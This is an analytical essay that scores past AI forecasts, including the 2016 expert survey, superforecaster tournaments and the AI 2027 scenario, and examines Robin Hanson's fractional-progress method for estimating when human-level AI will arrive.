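If a measure of progress rises steadily, people can forecast by extending the trend. Most published AI forecasts instead rely on someone's judgement, and are usually guesses at the year when machines will first reach a particular milestone. Many of those years have passed, so we can compare the guesses with what happened.

### Chess and Go

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and other AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet, but the program Deep Thought beat him in 1989.

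Forecasts about Go erred in the opposite direction. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
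|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a program is chess champion | At most 10 years | 39 years, if Deep Blue's match counts |
| Levy, 1968: a program beats him in a match | More than 10 years | 21 years |
| Hut, 1997: a program beats the best people at Go | Perhaps 100 years | 19 years |
| Coulom, 2014: the same | About 10 years | 2 years |

Well-informed people were therefore wrong by a factor of four or five in both directions. We can't use the table to estimate how often that happens, because people repeat these stories mainly for the size of the error. A 1958 forecast that chess would take 40 years would have been right, but people would have had little reason to remember it.

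Simply extending the trend in chess programs' ratings from 1957 to the early 1980s would have worked quite well as a forecast. It would have predicted that programs would reach Kasparov's level in about 1994. Go had no comparably steady trend to extend, and AlphaGo used a method that earlier programs had lacked.

### Scoring 32 forecasts from 2016

A fairer test uses a list of forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, such as the one in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The survey asked machine-learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. Each researcher received four of the tasks at random. Some gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one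 of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

The table shows the median answers for some of the tasks. The last column gives the verdicts of Levermore (2023), who assessed all 32 tasks in February 2023.

| Task | Years until even odds | Chance within 10 years | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | No |
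| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 5 | 70% | No |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 7 | 25% | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | No |
| Transcribe noisy speech as well as a typical person | 10 | 65% | Yes |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game it plays well | 10 | 30% | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 5% | No |

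Levermore used only the answers given in years. The survey was six and a half years old, and he subtracted one year because a feasible task could still take a laboratory up to a year to do. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine tasks to become feasible within five and a half years, and he judged that ten had been achieved.

Getting the total right isn't enough, because a forecaster could expect nine successes and pick the wrong nine. The *Brier score* checks each forecast separately:

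Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The experts scored 0.21, which Levermore considered fairly good. But a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave every one a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have done almost as well, scoring 0.22. The experts did know something about which tasks would come first. Half of the eight tasks with at least even odds happened, compared with a quarter of the other 24. They lost most of this advantage because six tasks counted as 10% forecasts came true, and each scored 0.81.

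The scoring method partly explains those six. For each task, Levermore used the experts' probability for the latest earlier date for which they had given one, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10% at five and a half years. A smooth curve through the same answers would give a higher probability.

He also tested whether the experts had been too cautious or too bold in general, by moving all their dates and scoring them again.

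| Dates moved | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Not moved | 0.21 |
| Earlier by a factor of 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Earlier by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |

Every shift made the score worse, which Levermore took as slight evidence for trusting the experts' dates. The evidence is slight partly because, for 13 of the 32 tasks, the 10% date was exactly five years, so a small delay pushes it past the cut-off. The scores for later dates match a calculation in which those forecasts then drop from 10% to zero. If they instead stay at 10%, the two scores are 0.23 and 0.24. The small number of tasks also weakens the evidence, because it gives the original score a standard error of about 0.05, larger than most of the differences in the table.

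### Who decides whether a forecast came true?

Some copies of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, give a score of 0.19 instead of 0.21. The first version counted StarCraft as met and the task of explaining a machine's moves as unmet. Two days later, Levermore reversed both verdicts after discussing them with readers. The number of milestones counted as met stayed at ten. The StarCraft reversal didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The score changed only because of the explanation task, which the experts had given a 10% chance.

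The evidence for that reversal was weak. ChatGPT had explained its own moves in Scrabble, and when Levermore asked it to imagine watching a program play an Atari game, it clearly described what the program was doing. But the task was to explain a machine's actual choices in any game that the machine plays well, and a description of an imaginary game doesn't explain any actual choices.

The Atari task is even harder to settle. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of a standard benchmark. Katja Grace, who had run the survey with colleagues, concluded that the task was more likely than not to be feasible. There are hundreds of Atari games, but the benchmark's makers had picked most of the 57 at random from a larger list, so a program that could play all 57 could probably learn the others without much extra work. Levermore still marked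 the task as unmet three years later. If he had followed Grace, the experts' score would have been 0.24.

Changing whether a task with a 10% forecast is judged to have been met moves the score by 0.025. Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 tasks had been met. If all the doubtful tasks had 10% forecasts, the same expert answers could score anywhere from 0.14, which is good, to 0.34, which is worse than random guessing.

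The word "feasible" causes much of this trouble. The experts gave a 90% chance that within six years it would be feasible for AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. By 2023 no program had done so, but hardly any leading laboratory was trying. The experts may have been wrong about the difficulty, or perhaps a well-funded team could have done it at any time. Levermore counted only public achievements, which are easier to check, but that is a stricter standard than the feasibility the experts were asked to predict.

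A precise question has its own problems. Metaculus, a website where the public posts forecasts, asked in 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system would be announced. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
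- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

These were sensible choices for 2020, when game-playing programs and language models were separate fields and a system that could do both would have been remarkable. They work poorly now. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. Language models are trained on a large part of the web, so their makers would struggle to show that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. A company also has little commercial reason to train its best model to play a video game from 1984.

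The forecast date on this question therefore depends on what machines can do, whether anyone runs the tests, and how strictly the site applies its rules. Someone could think that current systems are far more capable than the question's author had in mind and still predict a late date. However, the conditions prevent an endless argument about the meaning of "general", like the one that the dispute over human-level intelligence in *Nature* turned into.

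### What later results do to the record

Levermore's verdicts are now more than three years old. In a comment on the same post, he said he thought GPT-4, released in March 2023, met the essay task he had just marked as unmet. That date is close to the seven-year mark at which the experts had given the task even odds, but much earlier than the other group's forecast of a 25% chance within ten years would suggest.

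The forecast for the Putnam contest has been the furthest off so far. The experts had given AI even odds of reaching this milestone within 35 years, and it took fewer than ten. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human entrant got 90. The experts' forecast was too late by about the same proportion as Simon and Newell's chess forecast was too early.

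DeepSeek's result calls for some caution because the questions had been public for a year and the company reported its own score. However, the certified gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was earned on new problems, so machines had clearly become very good at contest mathematics. If one event that the experts gave a 5% chance happened among 32 forecasts, that would not show that they forecast badly. The tasks are also not independent. If language models are better at mathematics than people expected, several forecasts fail together, and counting each as a separate error exaggerates how much we have learned about the forecasters.

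### Different questions, different dates

The essay forecasts differed because one group estimated the chance of success within a given number of years, while the other estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach a given level. The two kinds of answer should agree, but in the 2016 survey they often didn't. Respondents who answered in years gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of success by mid-2026, while those who answered in probabilities gave only 16 tasks that chance. Adding up the probabilities for all the tasks gives at least 18 expected successes for those who answered in years and about 13 for those who answered in probabilities.

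The effect varies by task. Levermore compared ten tasks and found that the second wording produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. AI Impacts saw the same pattern when it asked members of the public the questions, so the effect isn't limited to experts.

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, also depended on how the question was asked. The median respondent gave even odds of HLMI within 40 years when asked for the year, but only a 30% chance when asked how likely it was within 40 years.

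A much larger gap appeared when researchers were asked about jobs instead of tasks. One group answered questions about four occupations, named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and then said when machines could do all occupations. The median answer was a 50% chance within 90 years. This is inconsistent with the 40-year forecast for HLMI, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. The forecast for the job of AI researcher alone was 50 years, which is also later than the forecast for every task. Respondents put the chance of success within 20 years at 10% when asked about tasks and 0.01% when asked about occupations.

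AI Impacts repeated the survey in later years with nearly identical questions, and the gap persisted. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers. The 2022 date for tasks comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The 2024 survey was not published until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the 2024 survey in Portfolio, reports that the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording probably contribute.

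Thinking through particular jobs may remind people of obstacles that they overlook when they consider "every task" in the abstract. If so, the later dates are better thought out. Or people may treat the end of all human occupations as a social change that would take longer than the technology. In that case, the later dates are predictions about adoption, although the survey asked about feasibility.

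Quoting only one of the two dates is misleading. Newspapers usually quote the date for tasks, which makes researchers look confident that human-level machines will arrive within a working lifetime. A reader who saw only the other date would conclude that researchers don't expect this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions, which for 2023 gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This wide range summarizes the answers more fairly, although the average of two contradictory views isn't necessarily more accurate than either.

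Changes in the answers to a single question are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording stays the same. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT came out, the expected date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Felton (2024) reports in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that respondents gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 shorter-term tasks. The date by which they expected a machine to write a bestselling novel moved from some time after 2050 to just before 2030.

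Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but the direction of the revisions shouldn't be predictable. If they had weighed the evidence properly in 2022, their forecasts would have been about as likely to move later as earlier afterward. But the forecast date for tasks has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, when it was 2061. Three moves in the same direction are only weak evidence that researchers had underestimated the pace of progress.

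Some of the movement could also come from who answers. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It sent 19,874 emails and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Nobody knows how the 90% who didn't reply would have answered. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a possible bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to work on it.

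### Recent scorecards

The forecasts of high-level machine intelligence can't be scored for a long time, but shorter-term ones can. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018), a policy researcher, calculated a Brier score of 0.22 for his AI predictions for a single year. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend. He did worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a feeling that some subfield was "hot".

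In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI systems later reached on the MMLU and MATH benchmarks. The experts came closer than the superforecasters, so knowing the field helped more than general skill at forecasting.

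The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports newer forecasts of METR's time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours.

The expert figure implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace of METR's whole series since 2019. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, measured at a 50% success rate, and at that pace the horizon would be nearly six hours by December. The experts' forecast therefore implied that progress would slow down. Their longer forecast implies an even sharper slowdown. Growth at seven months per doubling would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave even odds of reaching that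 length only by 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

The institute has also had trouble with how its questions are resolved. It asked its panel to predict what share of members would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the text after critics objected. A forecaster could be certain that about 23% of the panel will pick that scenario and still think that rapid progress has almost no chance.

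*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months to arrive. Todd also found that his own March 2025 article, which critics had called hype, gave figures for the end of 2026 that were too low.

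These forecasts cover a single eighteen-month period, however, and most depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who tended to expect rapid progress would have looked accurate over this period, whether from insight or habit. Someone with the same tendency who bet against Levy in 1968 would have lost.

A forecast can also overestimate the pace of progress when most others underestimate it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each measurable prediction for 2025 a speed, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall speed was about 0.65, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about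 0.75.

At 0.65 times the scenario's speed, events that it places 12 months after publication would take about 18. Its final stage, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. The two forecasters were grading their own work, which gave them a reason to be lenient, but they still found that progress was slower than they had predicted. The estimate depends on the averaging method. They grouped similar predictions first, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

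A speed below 1 also changes over time. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, not counting any help from AI itself. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo said in the autumn that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, would probably come in 2027 after all. The magazine describes a METR report from November as the most influential new evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its development, as measured by well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

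Even if forecasters had a good record on benchmarks, we wouldn't know whom to believe about the more distant future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the year's questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades, can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how AI systems with those scores will affect the rest of the world.

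## Why do estimates of past progress and forecasts of future progress disagree?

The usual way to forecast human-level AI is to ask researchers for a date. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, proposed asking them about the past instead. He wanted to know how far a subfield had come in the last twenty years, as a share of the whole distance from where it stood then to human-level ability. An answer to this question is a *fractional-progress estimate*. If the subfield keeps moving at the same speed,

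years from start to finish = years of progress ÷ share covered

If a researcher says the field covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance would take 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years at that rate, leaving 380 to go. An answer of 10% would leave 180 years. Researchers asked directly for a date have more often given dates 40 or 50 years away.

### What Hanson's veterans said

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in two decades, and a few other veterans there roughly agreed. He then asked researchers he met at talks and workshops the same question. The table gives some of their answers from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), with the number of years left if progress continued at the same rate.

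| Year asked | Researcher | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
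| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why he trusted researchers' estimates of past progress more than the dates they forecast. People who think about something distant and abstract tend to rely on a simple theory and forget the messy details. For example, someone may be sure of having a happy marriage one day but much less sure about next week with a particular partner. But a researcher who has spent 20 years on one set of problems remembers the obstacles that nobody has overcome.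 Hanson also pointed out that researchers give inconsistent dates when the wording of the question changes, as AI Impacts' surveys show.

Direct forecasts change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, followed by a sudden shift in early 2026, when many experts began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Some of that shift may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but Hanson would expect large swings from people who rely on a general impression.

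His argument has a gap, though, because a fractional-progress estimate also depends on the total work required, most of which nobody has done yet. Veterans know what their field has achieved, but if they underestimate what remains, their estimate of the share completed will be too large, however well they remember the last 20 years.

### Newcomers and veterans

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey, but about the time since they had started in their area rather than the last 20 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers at a constant speed and counts the years from 2020.

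| Who answered | People | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a 2012 answer of 5%. At 5% every 20 years, the full distance would take 400 years, and subtracting the 20 years already past and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372. If the middle answer had been 10%, the figure would have been 172.

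In the 2016 survey, extrapolating from past progress and asking directly for a date give the same forecast. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, which is also 36 years from 2020. So extrapolation doesn't always give a longer forecast than the direct question. The exact match is probably luck, since other wordings of the direct question gave quite different dates.

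Estimates of progress depend heavily on who is asked. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed such surveys, described Hanson's sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". The sample includes subfields, such as analogical reasoning, that nobody named in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which was limited to machine-learning researchers. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a review of Hanson's arguments, recounts the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had passed over a more rigorous survey in favour of an informal one whose results suited him. AI Impacts' survey was also more formal than Hanson's, but it had too few veterans to show what they think, as only eight respondents had the 20 years' experience that Hanson asked for.

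AI Impacts suggests that veterans' answers may imply longer waits because most of the progress was recent, or because newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. A preference for round numbers could also produce the pattern. Suppose a researcher with five years in a field and one with 20 both say they have seen "about 10%" of the progress needed. The newcomer's answer implies 5 ÷ 0.10 = 50 years in all and 45 to go, while the veteran's implies 180 to go, which is four times as long. In the survey, the implied wait from 2016 was about five times as long for those with at least 20 years' experience as for those with under ten.

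Another oddity suggests that respondents didn't think very hard about their percentages. Answers from people who named all of machine learning as their area implied a wait of 32 years to reach human level, compared with 44 years for people who named a narrower area such as robotics. But machine learning as a whole shouldn't reach human level before its parts do.

### Constant speed or doubling speed

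Suppose that a field's speed doubles every five years, and call its progress in the first five years u. The next three five-year periods bring 2u, 4u and 8u, so 20 years bring 15u. If this is 5% of the distance, u is a third of a percentage point. After n periods the total is

u + 2u + 4u + … = (2ⁿ − 1) × u

If the pace doubles every five years, progress reaches 100% when 2ⁿ − 1 = 300, where n is the number of five-year periods. This makes n about 8.2 and the total time about 41 years, so only 21 years remain, compared with 380 at constant speed.

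The same calculation for other answers and doubling times gives these years left:

| Covered in 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 | 16 |

If progress continues at a constant speed, the forecast depends almost entirely on the expert's estimate of the percentage of progress made so far. If the speed doubles every five years, estimates of 1% and 10% lead to forecasts only 17 years apart, and it matters more how long the acceleration will last.

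Hanson asked his experts about acceleration. According to AI Impacts, three said the speed was steady, four said it was rising, two said it was falling, and the other six gave no answer. In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress in their area was accelerating. Neither result gives a doubling time. If speed had doubled every five years over the 20 years, the second decade would have brought 80% of the progress, and a veteran would surely have noticed. If it had doubled only once, the second decade would have brought 59%, and the same veteran could easily have reported no noticeable change. Yet even that slow acceleration, if it continued, would cut the wait from 380 years to 68.

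Acceleration doesn't fully explain the gap between newcomers and veterans. If a field has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, with its speed doubling every five years, a researcher who joined five years ago would estimate 178 more years by assuming the average speed they have seen stays constant. A researcher who was there from the start would estimate 380 by the same method. The ratio between these estimates is about two, compared with five in the survey.

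### What a constant speed assumes about resources

The strength of the case for acceleration depends on why progress was steady before. In the 20 years before Hanson's first post, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Critics of the 372-year figure argue that anyone who extends the old pace of progress must also extend the old growth in computing. Over 372 years, that growth would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶.

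A more careful version of the calculation treats the price of computing separately from spending on it. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, it will be about 10⁴⁸ times cheaper after 372 years. Economic growth of 3.5% a year would allow spending to grow by a factor of at least 10⁵ over the same period. Together, these changes would allow about 10⁵³ times the computing that OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3. That is beyond physical limits, and far more than the critics think evolution needed to produce human brains. They conclude that experts' percentages must rise faster as resources grow, so the last 90% needn't take nine times as long as the first 10%.

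The objection is strong if computing power limits the field. If the field lacks ideas instead, a computer of any size might be of no use until someone had them, and progress could stay slow. Hanson can't rely heavily on this reply, because he has argued that hardware drives part of the progress.

In *Researcher returns diminish*, a post defending his book on brain emulations (computer copies of particular human brains), Hanson measured the distance in economic growth instead of years. If the world economy doubles every 15 years, three centuries contain 20 doublings, and each brings AI about one step closer. He added that research progress seems to grow only with the square root of the number of researchers, so doubling the pace takes four times as many people. On this view, steady progress requires exponential growth in resources. The view is coherent, but it doesn't establish how many doublings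 are needed, and for that number Hanson again relied on the experts' percentages.

In the 2025 interview *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He estimates that his team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years. A reader commenting on the interview argued that exponential improvement and exponentially harder steps can cancel out, leaving linear progress. Progress could therefore continue at a constant speed, but a forecast that it will needs more support than the fact that past progress felt steady.

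### A finish line that moves

Karpathy's nines also illustrate the missing unit. Suppose a driving system has to complete 99.999% of trips safely. One that manages 90% has gone nine-tenths of the way if we count trips, but a fifth of the way if we count nines. Hanson let each expert choose the unit. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences. Judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and only 7.9% as describing something important in the video. Either number could be used as the share of the distance covered, and so could a much lower one, since the videos were simple.

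For some subfields, even the end point is unclear. Timothy Meese, who studies early visual processing in humans, told Hanson that his field had come 5% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. That goal makes sense for a machine that sees, but it is hard to say what it would mean for research on how people see.

Even a clear goal can be farther away than it looks. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, Newman argues that people discover what some problems involve only as they solve them. Developers can't learn how a driverless car handles rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and the car won't drive far enough to meet many fire engines until it can handle rubbish. When Newman wrote in 2023, 16 years after a promising DARPA contest, driverless cars had covered millions of miles and were still running into new problems. People disabled them by putting traffic cones on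 their bonnets, and one drove into wet concrete.

An estimate of the fraction of problems solved can hide real progress if researchers keep discovering new problems. Suppose a field has solved 10 of what its researchers think are 100 problems. Ten years later it has solved 20, but that work has revealed 100 more. The estimate is still 10%, although the field has solved twice as many problems. Someone who extrapolates from the first estimate will be too optimistic, because the total keeps growing.

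The distance to the goal can also shrink. *AGI Timelines* notes that "subfield" may mean a set of tasks, such as vision, or an approach to building intelligence, such as genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by copying the best ones with random changes). If one approach works well enough, nobody has to finish the others, so progress in the median subfield is a poor guide to when the goal will be reached. Newman likewise accepts that particular tasks, such as chess, are often solved early because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

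AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know how much progress remained. Excluding subfields that machines have mastered could also make AI progress look slower than it is. McCorduck made a similar complaint, that AI researchers are left with only the unsolved problems. The exclusions made little difference here. AI Impacts dropped only four of 111 answers from the 2016 survey, and Hanson's median is still 5% if his two finished entries are included as zero years. Hanson also guarded against the opposite bias by asking people to judge their field as they had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well.

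### How the estimates have aged

Cardie's estimate for language implied progress of one percentage point a year, which would put the field about a third of the way to human level in 2026. Kautz's lower figure implied even less. Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions about a text so well that it is hard to find an ordinary language task from the early 1990s on which the best of them are clearly worse than people. In 2025 one of them beat real people in a three-party Turing test. Cardie may still have been right that the field had covered 20% of the distance by 2013, but the assumption of constant speed was wrong, because the field covered most of the other 80% in little more than a decade. Kautz had noticed an acceleration over the five years before his estimate.

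Mitchell's estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning implied that the field would now be at 8.5%. Her early research used letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" About ten years after her estimate, an OpenAI language model solved nine out of ten such puzzles in one informal trial. Systems have since come close to solving ARC-AGI-2, whose grid puzzles also require the solver to apply a rule from one case to another. People use analogies far more widely, for instance in law and everyday conversation, so these results don't prove that the work is finished, but they make 8.5% very hard to defend.

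Robotic grasping has progressed much less. Humanoid robots that the startup Tau Robotics sends to clean homes in San Francisco still need a lot of human guidance, according to a 2026 notice beside MIT Technology Review's *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance*. The very short time horizon that METR estimated for making coffee in the real world is consistent with this. Dollar's "under 1%" was probably too low even in 2014, but he was right that his field had most of its progress still to come. He had also told Hanson that progress was speeding up, which the figure of 2,000 years does not account for.

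Husfeldt's estimate for explanation is harder to judge. Language models write fluent explanations that people can usually follow, but it is much less certain that these explanations describe how the models actually reached their answers.

The extrapolations were generally least accurate for tasks that systems could learn from huge collections of text, and most accurate for tasks that require handling physical objects. Hanson had said in 2019 that past experience is relevant only while the field stays in a similar "regime" of problems, tools, people and incentives. Language models trained on much of the web look like a change of regime. Hanson's exception for such changes is reasonable, but it makes his method much less useful for forecasting, because the researchers he asked could not predict the change from past progress.

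In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a later article for the website Return, Hanson put the median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150 and offered to bet that it wouldn't arrive within 30 years. That date includes AI made by copying human brains, which he thought slightly more likely to come first than AI based on language models. He wrote that impressive demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, that one of them drew him into the field in 1983, and that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on demonstrations, and an equally good reason to distrust his survey, because it asked people to judge a distance.

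He now prefers to look at the share of the world's income spent on AI. Money has a unit and a true zero, and nobody has to guess where human level lies. But he expects a long wait because AI's share has been very low and has risen very slowly, which again assumes a constant speed. For example, a share of 0.1% that doubled every year would pass 50% in nine years.

### Remembering what one expected

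Hanson's case depends on people judging the past better than the future, but psychologists have found a systematic error in judgements about the past. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that one had expected it. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they actually had.

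Hindsight could bias fractional-progress estimates downward. A problem looks easier once it has been solved, so a veteran may give too little credit for solving it, while the unsolved problems look as hard as ever. Hanson's post gives a possible example from 1991, when he presented a paper on probability at a leading AI conference and someone asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012 everyone in the field took the maths for granted, and a researcher who had arrived late might not have counted its acceptance as progress. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is among AI researchers.

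Memory is also a poor guide to whether an advance surprised people. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* expresses amazement that in 2016 a panel of 352 experts expected AI to write good school history essays by 2023. Its author had not expected this advance and thinks few journalists, technology executives or teachers would have predicted it. But the experts who answered in years gave this task much better odds than those who answered in probabilities, so someone could quote the survey to show either that experts foresaw language models or that they didn't.

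Without the record, each side would have had to rely on memory. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that recontacted members of the 2016 panel three years later and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. Researchers could do the same with Hanson's question. If Cardie now said that her field had covered only 5% of the distance by 2013, or as much as 50%, the change would show how much a judgement about the past depends on what has happened since.
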